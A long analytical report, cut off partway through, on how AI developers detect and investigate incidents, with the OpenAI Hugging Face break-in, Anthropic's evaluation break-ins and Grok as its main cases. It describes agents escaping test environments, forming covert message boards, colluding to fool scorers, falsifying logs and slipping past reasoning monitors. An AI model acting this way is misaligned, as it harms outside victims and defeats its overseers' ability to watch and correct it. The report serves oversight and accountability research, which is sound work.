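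Reports and inspection records could also give plaintiffs new evidence. A safe harbor can protect the reports without making an unsafe practice lawful. A developer that ignores an examiner's warning will also be easier to sue. Supporters of supervision see this as an advantage, because the warning gives managers a reason to act before anyone is hurt.

Congress would have to make membership compulsory by law. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary body with antitrust protection. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that follow the body's standards. A developer could still refuse to join if it were willing to give up the government's business.

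## Do developers notice their own incidents?

A company can investigate an incident only after someone there learns of it. Outside auditors and legal deadlines can improve an investigation or speed up a report, but they usually depend on someone noticing the incident first. How often developers notice incidents is hard to measure, because nobody can directly count the ones that everyone missed.

### Who finds the incidents that become public

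In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 failures of AI systems between 2020 and 2026. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and removed older and irrelevant cases, then scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. The sample covers many kinds of AI system, not just the most advanced models.

For each case, the researchers used software to search the news reports and database entries for signs that the company had taken steps such as monitoring its system, reporting the failure or withdrawing the product. They matched these steps to parts of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework for managing AI risk.

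Companies' own monitoring found 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the other 456. The two groups scored very differently.

| Rating | Found by internal monitoring (24 incidents) | Found by outsiders (456 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

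"Compliant" here means only that there is public evidence of the practice. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so the companies could not have broken it.

The study does not reliably show that companies rarely notice their own failures, or that the few that do are far better run. An incident that a company catches and fixes early seldom reaches a public database. Suppose companies caught 1,000 incidents themselves and only 24 became public, while outsiders exposed 456. Companies would have found 69 percent of all detected incidents, but only 5 percent of those in the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that the 24 cases probably come from unusually well-governed companies.

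The compliance gap is also hard to interpret because the rating is partly circular. The software judged whether a company followed the AI Act's monitoring rule from words about monitoring and from how the incident came to light, so finding an incident through internal monitoring itself counted as evidence of compliance. The NIST rating depends less on how the incident was found, because monitoring is only one of its five parts. Its gap is less than twofold, compared with about seventeenfold for the compliance rating. The smaller gap is a better guide to whether companies that detect their own incidents also handle them better, although 24 cases are too few to say by how much.

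What the study does establish is narrower. When an AI failure became public, the company's own monitoring was seldom the reason.

### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three hacking incidents. The earliest dated from April, so routine monitoring had missed it for about three months.

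The models were not especially subtle. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package. But until Anthropic's search, neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew that the Irregular test environment Anthropic was using had a live internet connection.

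When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and those two had not noticed the break-ins either. Without the search, these incidents might never have entered any database, so outsiders, who found 95 percent of the cases in the 480-incident study, are not a dependable backup for this kind of failure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the gap to the company's focus on monitoring the agents its employees use, which led it to overlook evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

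Reviewing a random sample of transcripts works well for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006. If staff had reviewed a random 10 percent of those transcripts, they would have had about a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and with a 1 percent sample, about a 6 percent chance. If the sample did include one, a reviewer would still have had to recognize what the model was doing.

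Developers can also overlook problems that their monitors have caught. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training tasks, such as those that a model can pass by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and the task stayed in use. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings, which will add work for reviewers, who were already struggling to keep up with the number of new tasks in the spring.

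After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's action if the agent seems to be escaping from its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and reports that the new blocking monitors catch such behavior reliably. A different set, which checks a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI case because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

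Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake. In July they wrote that the models attacked real systems because the models believed those systems were part of the exercise. They withdrew that claim in September after finding that the model behind the PyPI attack usually continued even when staff edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. Monitors and investigators therefore need evidence that was not written by the model, such as network logs.

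A good score on past incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic designed some of these monitors after learning what had gone wrong.

### Slow detection and fast response

On the night of July 18, 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model had been inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective.

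Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery, as California's does, could have shortened only the last nine days. To shorten the first 72, the deadline would have to start when the company *should* have known, as it can for pilots who report their mistakes to NASA.

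The model's instructions may help explain why nobody noticed. According to ABC News, they banned logins, new accounts, purchases, sharing personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not ban sending ordinary forms. A monitor that checked only for the banned actions could have missed the tip. Any developer that writes its monitoring rules from a list of things it has already thought of could have the same problem.

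The tip also shows how a developer's threshold for severity affects what it reports. Anthropic reported on September 9 that its search of about 481 million transcripts had found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. It discovered the tip 19 days later. This doesn't contradict the earlier report, because Anthropic considers the tip and similar cases much less serious than the break-ins. But someone who read only that report could easily have concluded that there was nothing else to find.

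A similar case involved people instead of a misbehaving model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to access Anthropic models they did not need for their work. This access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

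| Event | What led to its discovery | Time before Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Three other hacking incidents, the earliest in April | Staff searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| Contractors' unauthorized use of models, spring | An outsider sent a tip | Several weeks |
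| False murder tip, July 18 | Anthropic found it, in a period when it was reviewing its models' behavior | 72 days |

Developers can act within hours, as supporters of self-policing say, but in these cases the delay came before the response. An outside event also prompted the discovery of all four break-ins and the contractors' misuse.

All these examples come from Anthropic because it has published enough dates to calculate the delays. They are poor evidence that it notices less than its competitors. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, did not make clear how long the company had taken to notice.

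### Tens of thousands of episodes

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

The figure covers any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment, hijacking a website, setting up a message board for agents or trying to get around a monitor. It includes failed attempts. Some episodes happened in the real world and others in tests, including tests in which staff deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

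Each of those events adds one to the total, but they have very different implications. In one incident that Mills mentions, OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, which harmed people outside the company. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails has shown a worrying tendency, but the control worked. If staff set up the test to provoke an escape, the attempt is a useful finding and might not be a failure of the company's controls.

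The total should also be compared with the number of runs. Mills notes that large developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces many episodes. A developer that recorded 20,000 episodes in 1 million runs would have a rate of 1 in 50. The same 20,000 episodes in 481 million transcripts, the size of Anthropic's wider search, would be a rate of about 1 in 24,000.

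Even a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests. Those tests were adversarial, and the model could not solve the task without escaping. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, so multiplying 1.5 percent by the number of customers' tasks could greatly overstate the number of escape attempts.

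The Axios figure is therefore good evidence that developers had a large backlog to examine and that the public knew about only a small part of it. It cannot show whether the models were becoming more or less safe.

### How the record can rise while harm falls

Better monitoring is hard to judge by the number of recorded incidents, because it can raise that number even when fewer incidents occur. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in one year and developers detect 5 percent of them, so they record 50. The next year, developers improve both their controls and their monitoring. Systems cause 600 incidents and developers detect 40 percent, so they record 240.

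| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 600 | Down 40% |
| Share detected | 5% | 40% | Eight times as high |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 240 | Nearly five times as high |
| Undetected incidents | 950 | 360 | Down 62% |

A newspaper would report that AI incidents had nearly quintupled in a year when they had actually fallen by 40 percent. Conversely, a company that cuts its monitoring budget will record fewer incidents, and its executives may sincerely believe that safety has improved.

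The 5 percent in this example is an assumption, not the 5 percent from the 480-incident study, which is the share of *public* incidents that companies found first.

The second correction is for growth in use. Suppose that agents completed 1 million tasks in the first year and 2 million in the second. The true rate then fell from 1 incident per 1,000 tasks to 0.3, a drop of 70 percent. The rate measures a developer's controls better than the count does, because a developer whose agents complete twice as many tasks under equally good controls should expect about twice as many incidents.

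The total number of incidents still matters to people outside the company. If true incidents had risen from 1,000 to 1,500 while use doubled, the rate would have fallen by 25 percent, but there would have been 500 more incidents. A regulator could truthfully say that the public was worse off, even though the developer was right that its product had become safer per task.

### The rise from 233 to 362

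Both corrections apply to the most widely quoted count of AI incidents. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024.

Human editors choose what enters the database from submissions that rely on sources such as news reports. Stanford HAI notes that this favors English-language media and prominent cases. A monitor run by the OECD collects news stories automatically in many languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, about 11 times the database's rate for 2025. Given this gap, a change in editors' time or reporters' interest could plausibly move either count by a large amount.

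The counts also change after publication. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps adding incidents from past years. The figure of 233 already appeared in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), so the later edition seems to compare an early count for 2024 with an early count for 2025. That is fairer than comparing an updated count with an early one, but both numbers are probably too low.

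AI use grew quickly over the same period. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the growing record to wider deployment, which gives people more chances to see small errors. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, reports from the same Index that 88 percent of surveyed organizations now use AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much each one uses it. As a rough indication of growth, OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

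Under different assumptions, the same rise of 55 percent can mean quite different things.

| Growth in AI use | Change in the share of incidents recorded | Implied change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Doubles | None | Down 22% |
| Doubles | Up by half | Down 48% |
| Doubles | Down 30%, for example because AI failures have become less newsworthy | Up 11% |

Even the correct row would be weak evidence about developers' internal controls, because the database includes many cases of people misusing AI. Mumtaz and colleagues' sample fell from 1,123 records to 568 when they removed malicious misuse and misinformation. More deepfake scams would raise the count without showing whether developers notice when an agent leaves its test environment.

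### Data that would settle the question

To compare one year with another, a developer could run the same detector over both years' transcripts. A change in the results would then be less likely to come from better monitoring. The developer would have to keep the older transcripts and publish the number of runs and the severity scale alongside the results. It should also report tests, employees' use and customers' use separately, and distinguish blocked attempts from incidents in its counts.

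The share of incidents that a detector misses is harder to estimate. One method is to have a separate team stage incidents in test environments without telling the monitoring team. If the monitoring team catches 150 of 200 staged incidents, the detection rate for that kind of incident is about 75 percent. Anthropic did something similar when it checked that its wider search found the four known break-ins again, but with so few cases, a search that catches only 60 percent of incidents would still find all four about one time in eight. Staged incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones, because people can only stage failures they have imagined.

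Two independent searches of the same transcripts provide another estimate of how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents, an outside evaluator finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The developer found 20 of the evaluator's 30, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of all incidents. If its 40 are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60. The two searches found 50 different incidents between them, so both missed about 10. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimated total is too low if both searches tend to miss the same kinds of incidents, as they would if both looked only for signs of internet access. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the known incidents, which could make such a comparison possible.

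Each incident report should also include who first noticed the incident and the dates when it happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected. Hoefer describes these three dates as separate clocks. The voluntary channels that US agencies have created for reporting incidents and near misses could collect this information in the same form from every developer.

The case for relying on internal investigation would be much stronger if developers caught most planted incidents within hours and outsiders rarely found a serious incident first. If developers kept missing planted incidents, or kept learning of real ones from victims and competitors, better post-mortems would not solve the problem, because a company can't start a post-mortem on an incident it doesn't know about.

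## Do investigations stop the same failures from happening again?

OpenAI's staff noticed misbehaving agents three times before the break-in at Hugging Face. The third time, they investigated, repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and inside Hugging Face by the end of the week. The break-in is therefore a good test of whether a company's own investigation prevents a repeat. It is also unusually well documented, because OpenAI published a long technical report on August 26, 2026, and independent investigators published their own account the same day.

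### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a test environment that it meant to keep off the internet. For the test, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability.

Agents that got stuck on a task used a shared internal service to leave messages for one another, and some found a way onto the internet. There they collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code between July 11 and July 13.

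Earlier signs had appeared in training, where agents were leaving each other notes by May 12 and had reached the internet by May 26.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | They did not get the significance across to the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
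| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff decided that the run could continue |
| July 5 | The shared service had crashed, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator control | They took the service offline, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe |
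| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day and made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The July 5 investigation stopped too early. Responders had the rebuilt service online early on July 6, and less than 47 hours later agents reached an outside website through a different flaw. The team had fixed specific flaws but not the conditions that made agents look for them: many tasks had no known solution, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and the agents still shared a service.

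Repairing an agent's surroundings also does not undo what the model has learned in them, a problem with no equivalent in ordinary software, where deleting faulty code removes the fault. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but the model's agents set up a new one on July 8.

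The OpenAI staff who handled the June 27 alert worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the board existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They would probably have found out by searching earlier alerts about the same service.

### What the two inquiries covered

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with a 91-page independent one, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The report's scope is narrower than a reader might expect from its length.

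| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | OpenAI set it as June 26 to July 13; nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later |
| Time spent | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Evidence | Security logs, training records and millions of past runs | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
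| Main causes | Cheating that training had rewarded, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, agents adopting each other's goals, and missing safeguards | Impossible tasks, and agents' readiness to help one another fool the scoring system |
| Left out | Why staff did not act sooner, which OpenAI said it was reviewing separately | How training produced the behavior, the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes |

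Both inquiries attribute the failures to impossible tasks, and the evidence for this is strong. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Anthropic's visa case followed the same pattern.

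METR reported the scale of the episode, which OpenAI's technical report does not give. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the evaluation to run experiments that might help the group.

The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. Many already knew how to produce the right answer but expected the system to check their method too. OpenAI's version of the system made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The right fix depends on the motive. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that is trying to steal them, but an agent that is trying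 to fool the scorer would continue until the developer rewards it for reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI's plan includes such rewards.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its set, in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler tampering that it had missed. The two statements may refer to different logs, but an investigator who reads METR's account can no longer assume that a transcript shows what an agent did.

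METR acknowledges other weaknesses. It could not question the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access, and it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

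OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR accepted no compensation apart from free use of OpenAI's models. However, it acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it considered how its report might affect their willingness to invite investigators in future.

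Wider access improved the findings. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, and METR started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its account. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has.

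The most important omission for preventing a repeat is that nobody outside OpenAI publicly assessed its planned fixes. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the findings and suggest changes, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a fuller inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months, so it could not finish before a developer restarts its tests as quickly as OpenAI did in July, after two days.

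### The warnings that executives set aside

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to models, networks and monitoring. Root-cause analysts would also ask why those evaluations had so little monitoring. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, gives part of the answer. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

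The newspaper saw the messages, but the two employees did not give their names. Their warning does not prove that more monitoring would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI's own analysis supports them on that point. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat favorable to OpenAI, because it had improved the monitors after studying the incident. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody did so on June 27.

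According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He conceded that the company needs to improve its safety work faster. Some outside researchers disputed that OpenAI acts promptly, saying it had at first disregarded flaws that let them read employees' internal messages. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, blamed weak security and sloppy training that made the models prone to dangerous actions, and said other AI companies were not much better.

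The reply did not address the executives' reason for refusing, which was the release schedule. Deadline pressure is also missing from the causes OpenAI named in August. The company said then that its technical report focused on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how staff had responded to early signs. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the public summary that they "should have".

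Internal investigators may struggle to identify a cause of this kind. The teams handling the incident reported regularly to OpenAI's executive leadership. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its security chief, made many of the daily decisions about security (凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026)). If deadline pressure contributed to the incident, investigators would have had to say so to the people who set the deadlines. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees safety, which could more easily ask whether deadlines played a part.

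### What OpenAI changed and what happened next

OpenAI shut down the research model in late July. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also said it was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued aims their developers did not intend.

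The action plan of August 26 covered security, monitoring, training and incident response. Its most promising change reverses the decision that on-call staff made on June 27. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so tired staff with a deadline have to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. The rule still depends on the monitor rating the alert as severe and on staff complying. OpenAI said it was working toward automatic shutdown for serious cases.

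On September 20, less than four weeks after the plan appeared, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any major training run of this kind continues. The company described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

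OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes how the company then built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. This was useful because OpenAI was looking for weaknesses and could fix them. It also suggests that a developer who had only inspected the new design would have overestimated its security.

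The next table sorts the events after OpenAI's first repair by whether they repeated an old failure.

| Event in 2026 | Repeat, new cause or late discovery? |
|---|---|
| July 8: agents reach the internet again | Repeat. The flaw was new, but the impossible tasks and the shared service were not |
| July 19: agents gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Mostly a continuation. Agents running on a different model reused stolen keys that earlier agents had left behind |
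| August 26: OpenAI reports that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts on May 26 | Late disclosure of an earlier event. OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July break-in |
| September 20: a research model gains limited internet access | Repeat of the same kind of failure, after the August plan |
| October 23: OpenAI reports that its models found new ways out | Repeat of the same kind of failure, in a deliberate test |

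Such a list orders incidents by when they happened, which can be long before anyone announces them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal at least a month after it happened.

The September escape is the most serious evidence against OpenAI's investigation, but it happened when the company had only partly carried out its plan. OpenAI had warned in August that some research systems still needed upgrades. It also responded far more strongly than in June, when staff let the run continue, so it had become better at stopping after a failure even though it had not yet learned to prevent one.

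OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, goes further. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). The company also monitors every internal use of a model with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

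Cutting off the live connection is a strong corrective action because the offline design is meant to leave no route to find. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and the offline design suggests that it had given up on blocking them one at a time. Monitoring every use with tools closes the gap that the two employees had pointed out.

A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but most of the delay on July 19 came before anyone gave that order. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents took control of OpenAI's own machines. The 30-minute rule and automatic shutdown are therefore more important than how quickly the system can halt output.

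eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing load from these measures at 20 percent during development. Managers with a launch date will be tempted to trim it, and the published measures include no explanation of how the company will resist the deadline pressure that executives cited before the break-in. The review before each stage could help if the reviewers can delay a launch.

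### Grok's repeated failures

xAI's chatbot Grok went through a similar sequence in 2025, without any break-in. After Grok's "white genocide" posts on X, the social network, on May 14, xAI said that the person who changed the system prompt had no authorization and had evaded the normal review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

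A similar incident had happened in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. Supporters of blameless post-mortems would not be surprised that this failed to prevent the May incident, because blaming one employee did not stop others from editing the prompt.

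On July 8, less than two months after the promises, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update that had brought back outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The instructions included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts. xAI apologized, removed the instructions and reworked the system.

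In both May and July, new instructions reached a very large audience without a test that caught the extreme answers they would produce. xAI did not say that anyone had evaded review in July, so a ban on unreviewed changes might not have prevented that failure. If xAI had asked in May why no test caught the change, as well as why no reviewer did, it might have found a fix that addressed both failures. If the promised monitoring team was in place by July, it did not keep the failure from lasting most of a day.

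Because xAI published the prompts, reporters could see that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and that it deleted the line after the scandal. This made the failure easier to explain but came too late to prevent it.

Grok's next major scandal had a different immediate cause. Around the start of 2026, users had it edit photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. X restricted the feature, but Reuters reporters found weeks later that Grok still often produced such images. The limits on the image tool were inadequate, and a better review of system prompts would not have caught the problem. However, a change had again reached the public without adequate safeguards. Whether this counts as a repeat depends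 on how broadly the cause is defined, so a company can make repeated failures look unrelated by describing each cause narrowly.

### What these sequences can prove

The OpenAI and Grok cases show that a failure can happen again even after an investigation and a fix. OpenAI's July repair closed known flaws but left agents with a reason to look for others. xAI's promised review addressed unauthorized edits, and approved edits still went untested. The two cases don't show how often internal investigations succeed, because when a fix works, there is usually no later incident to report.

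A short period without incidents is weak evidence that a fix worked. OpenAI's known escapes to the internet began on May 26, July 8 and September 20, about two months apart on average. If its later fixes had achieved nothing and escapes had kept occurring at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 65 days from October 1 to December 5 would still be about one in three. OpenAI would need nearly six months without an escape to bring that chance down to 5 percent, and longer if it ran fewer tests in the meantime.

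Another difficulty is that the dates of incidents alone cannot show whether an investigation worked. Companies tend to order a large investigation after an unusually bad stretch, and a more ordinary stretch would probably follow even if the investigation changed nothing. Newer models are also better at escaping, so a steady rate of escapes could mean that controls are improving quickly enough to keep up.

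Researchers usually handle such problems with a comparison group, which here would be a similar developer that had the same failures but did not investigate or fix them. None exists. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents, and the companies all had reason to tighten their controls during the same months. Anthropic is a poor substitute. It said in August that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, but it had not yet discovered the false murder tip that one of its models had sent in July. Comparing the incidents known in August would therefore have partly measured how hard each company had looked for them.

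The lack of a comparison group also limits the argument for regulation. No developer was running the same tests under a public inspector in July, so nobody can show from these cases that an inspector would have stopped the run on June 27 or found the deeper causes on July 5. An inspector with the authority to approve a restart might have asked better questions, or might have accepted the same technical explanation that OpenAI's responders did.

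A single company can make better comparisons. After the break-in, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, and again with its usual research setup. In some of these preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise computer systems outside the task was more than 100 times lower with the product setup. Because the evaluation stayed the same, this comparison is stronger evidence about a fix than any timeline of events.

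This fix still leaves a good deal of risk. If 100 times fewer agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would have taken part instead of 700, and a single agent found the 14 logins that it then shared with the others. OpenAI also removes some safeguards on purpose when it measures what a model can do, so it may not always be able to use this fix where it is most needed.

OpenAI could test its other fixes in the same way, by recreating the July conditions in a sealed environment and adding one change at a time. It could also compare research systems that have the new controls with those that don't have them yet, as long as the systems without them are used for low-risk work. If OpenAI let METR design some of these trials and publish the results, outsiders could judge whether the fixes work without waiting for another company to be hacked.

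## Does root-cause analysis reduce harm in hospitals?

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis since the 1990s, and researchers have published far more about its results there than at AI developers. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a guide funded by a US federal health agency, reports that since 1997 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, has required an analysis after the most serious events. These include operations on the wrong part of the body. A team of hospital staff usually has 45 days to complete the analysis.

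### Few studies measured harm to patients

Percarpio, Watts and Weeks (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Root Cause Analysis*, searched the medical literature up to September 2007 and found 38 case studies. Only 11 measured whether the analysis had worked. Three of those measured patients' health, and the other eight used process measures, which show whether staff carried out a change. If a hospital introduces a new hand gel, for example, a process measure could show that staff use it consistently even if infections haven't fallen.

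All 11 studies reviewed by Percarpio and colleagues reported that safety had improved. They found no controlled trials, however, so the improvements might have happened without the analyses. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies of hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and all ten reported improvements. The lack of any negative results in either review suggests that hospitals seldom publish their failures.

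*How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020), a later review, was less favorable. Only two of the 21 studies it examined could show to some extent that the analyses had made patients safer. The reviewers concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place, a conclusion quoted in TapRooT's *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?* TapRooT sells its own version of root-cause analysis, so it has a commercial interest in hospitals being dissatisfied with the methods they use.

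However, PSNet cites a 2013 study in which VA hospitals that performed fewer than four root-cause analyses had higher rates of harm from medical care than those that performed more. The analyses may have helped, but well-managed hospitals would probably perform more analyses and harm fewer patients even if the analyses had no effect.

### Strong and weak fixes

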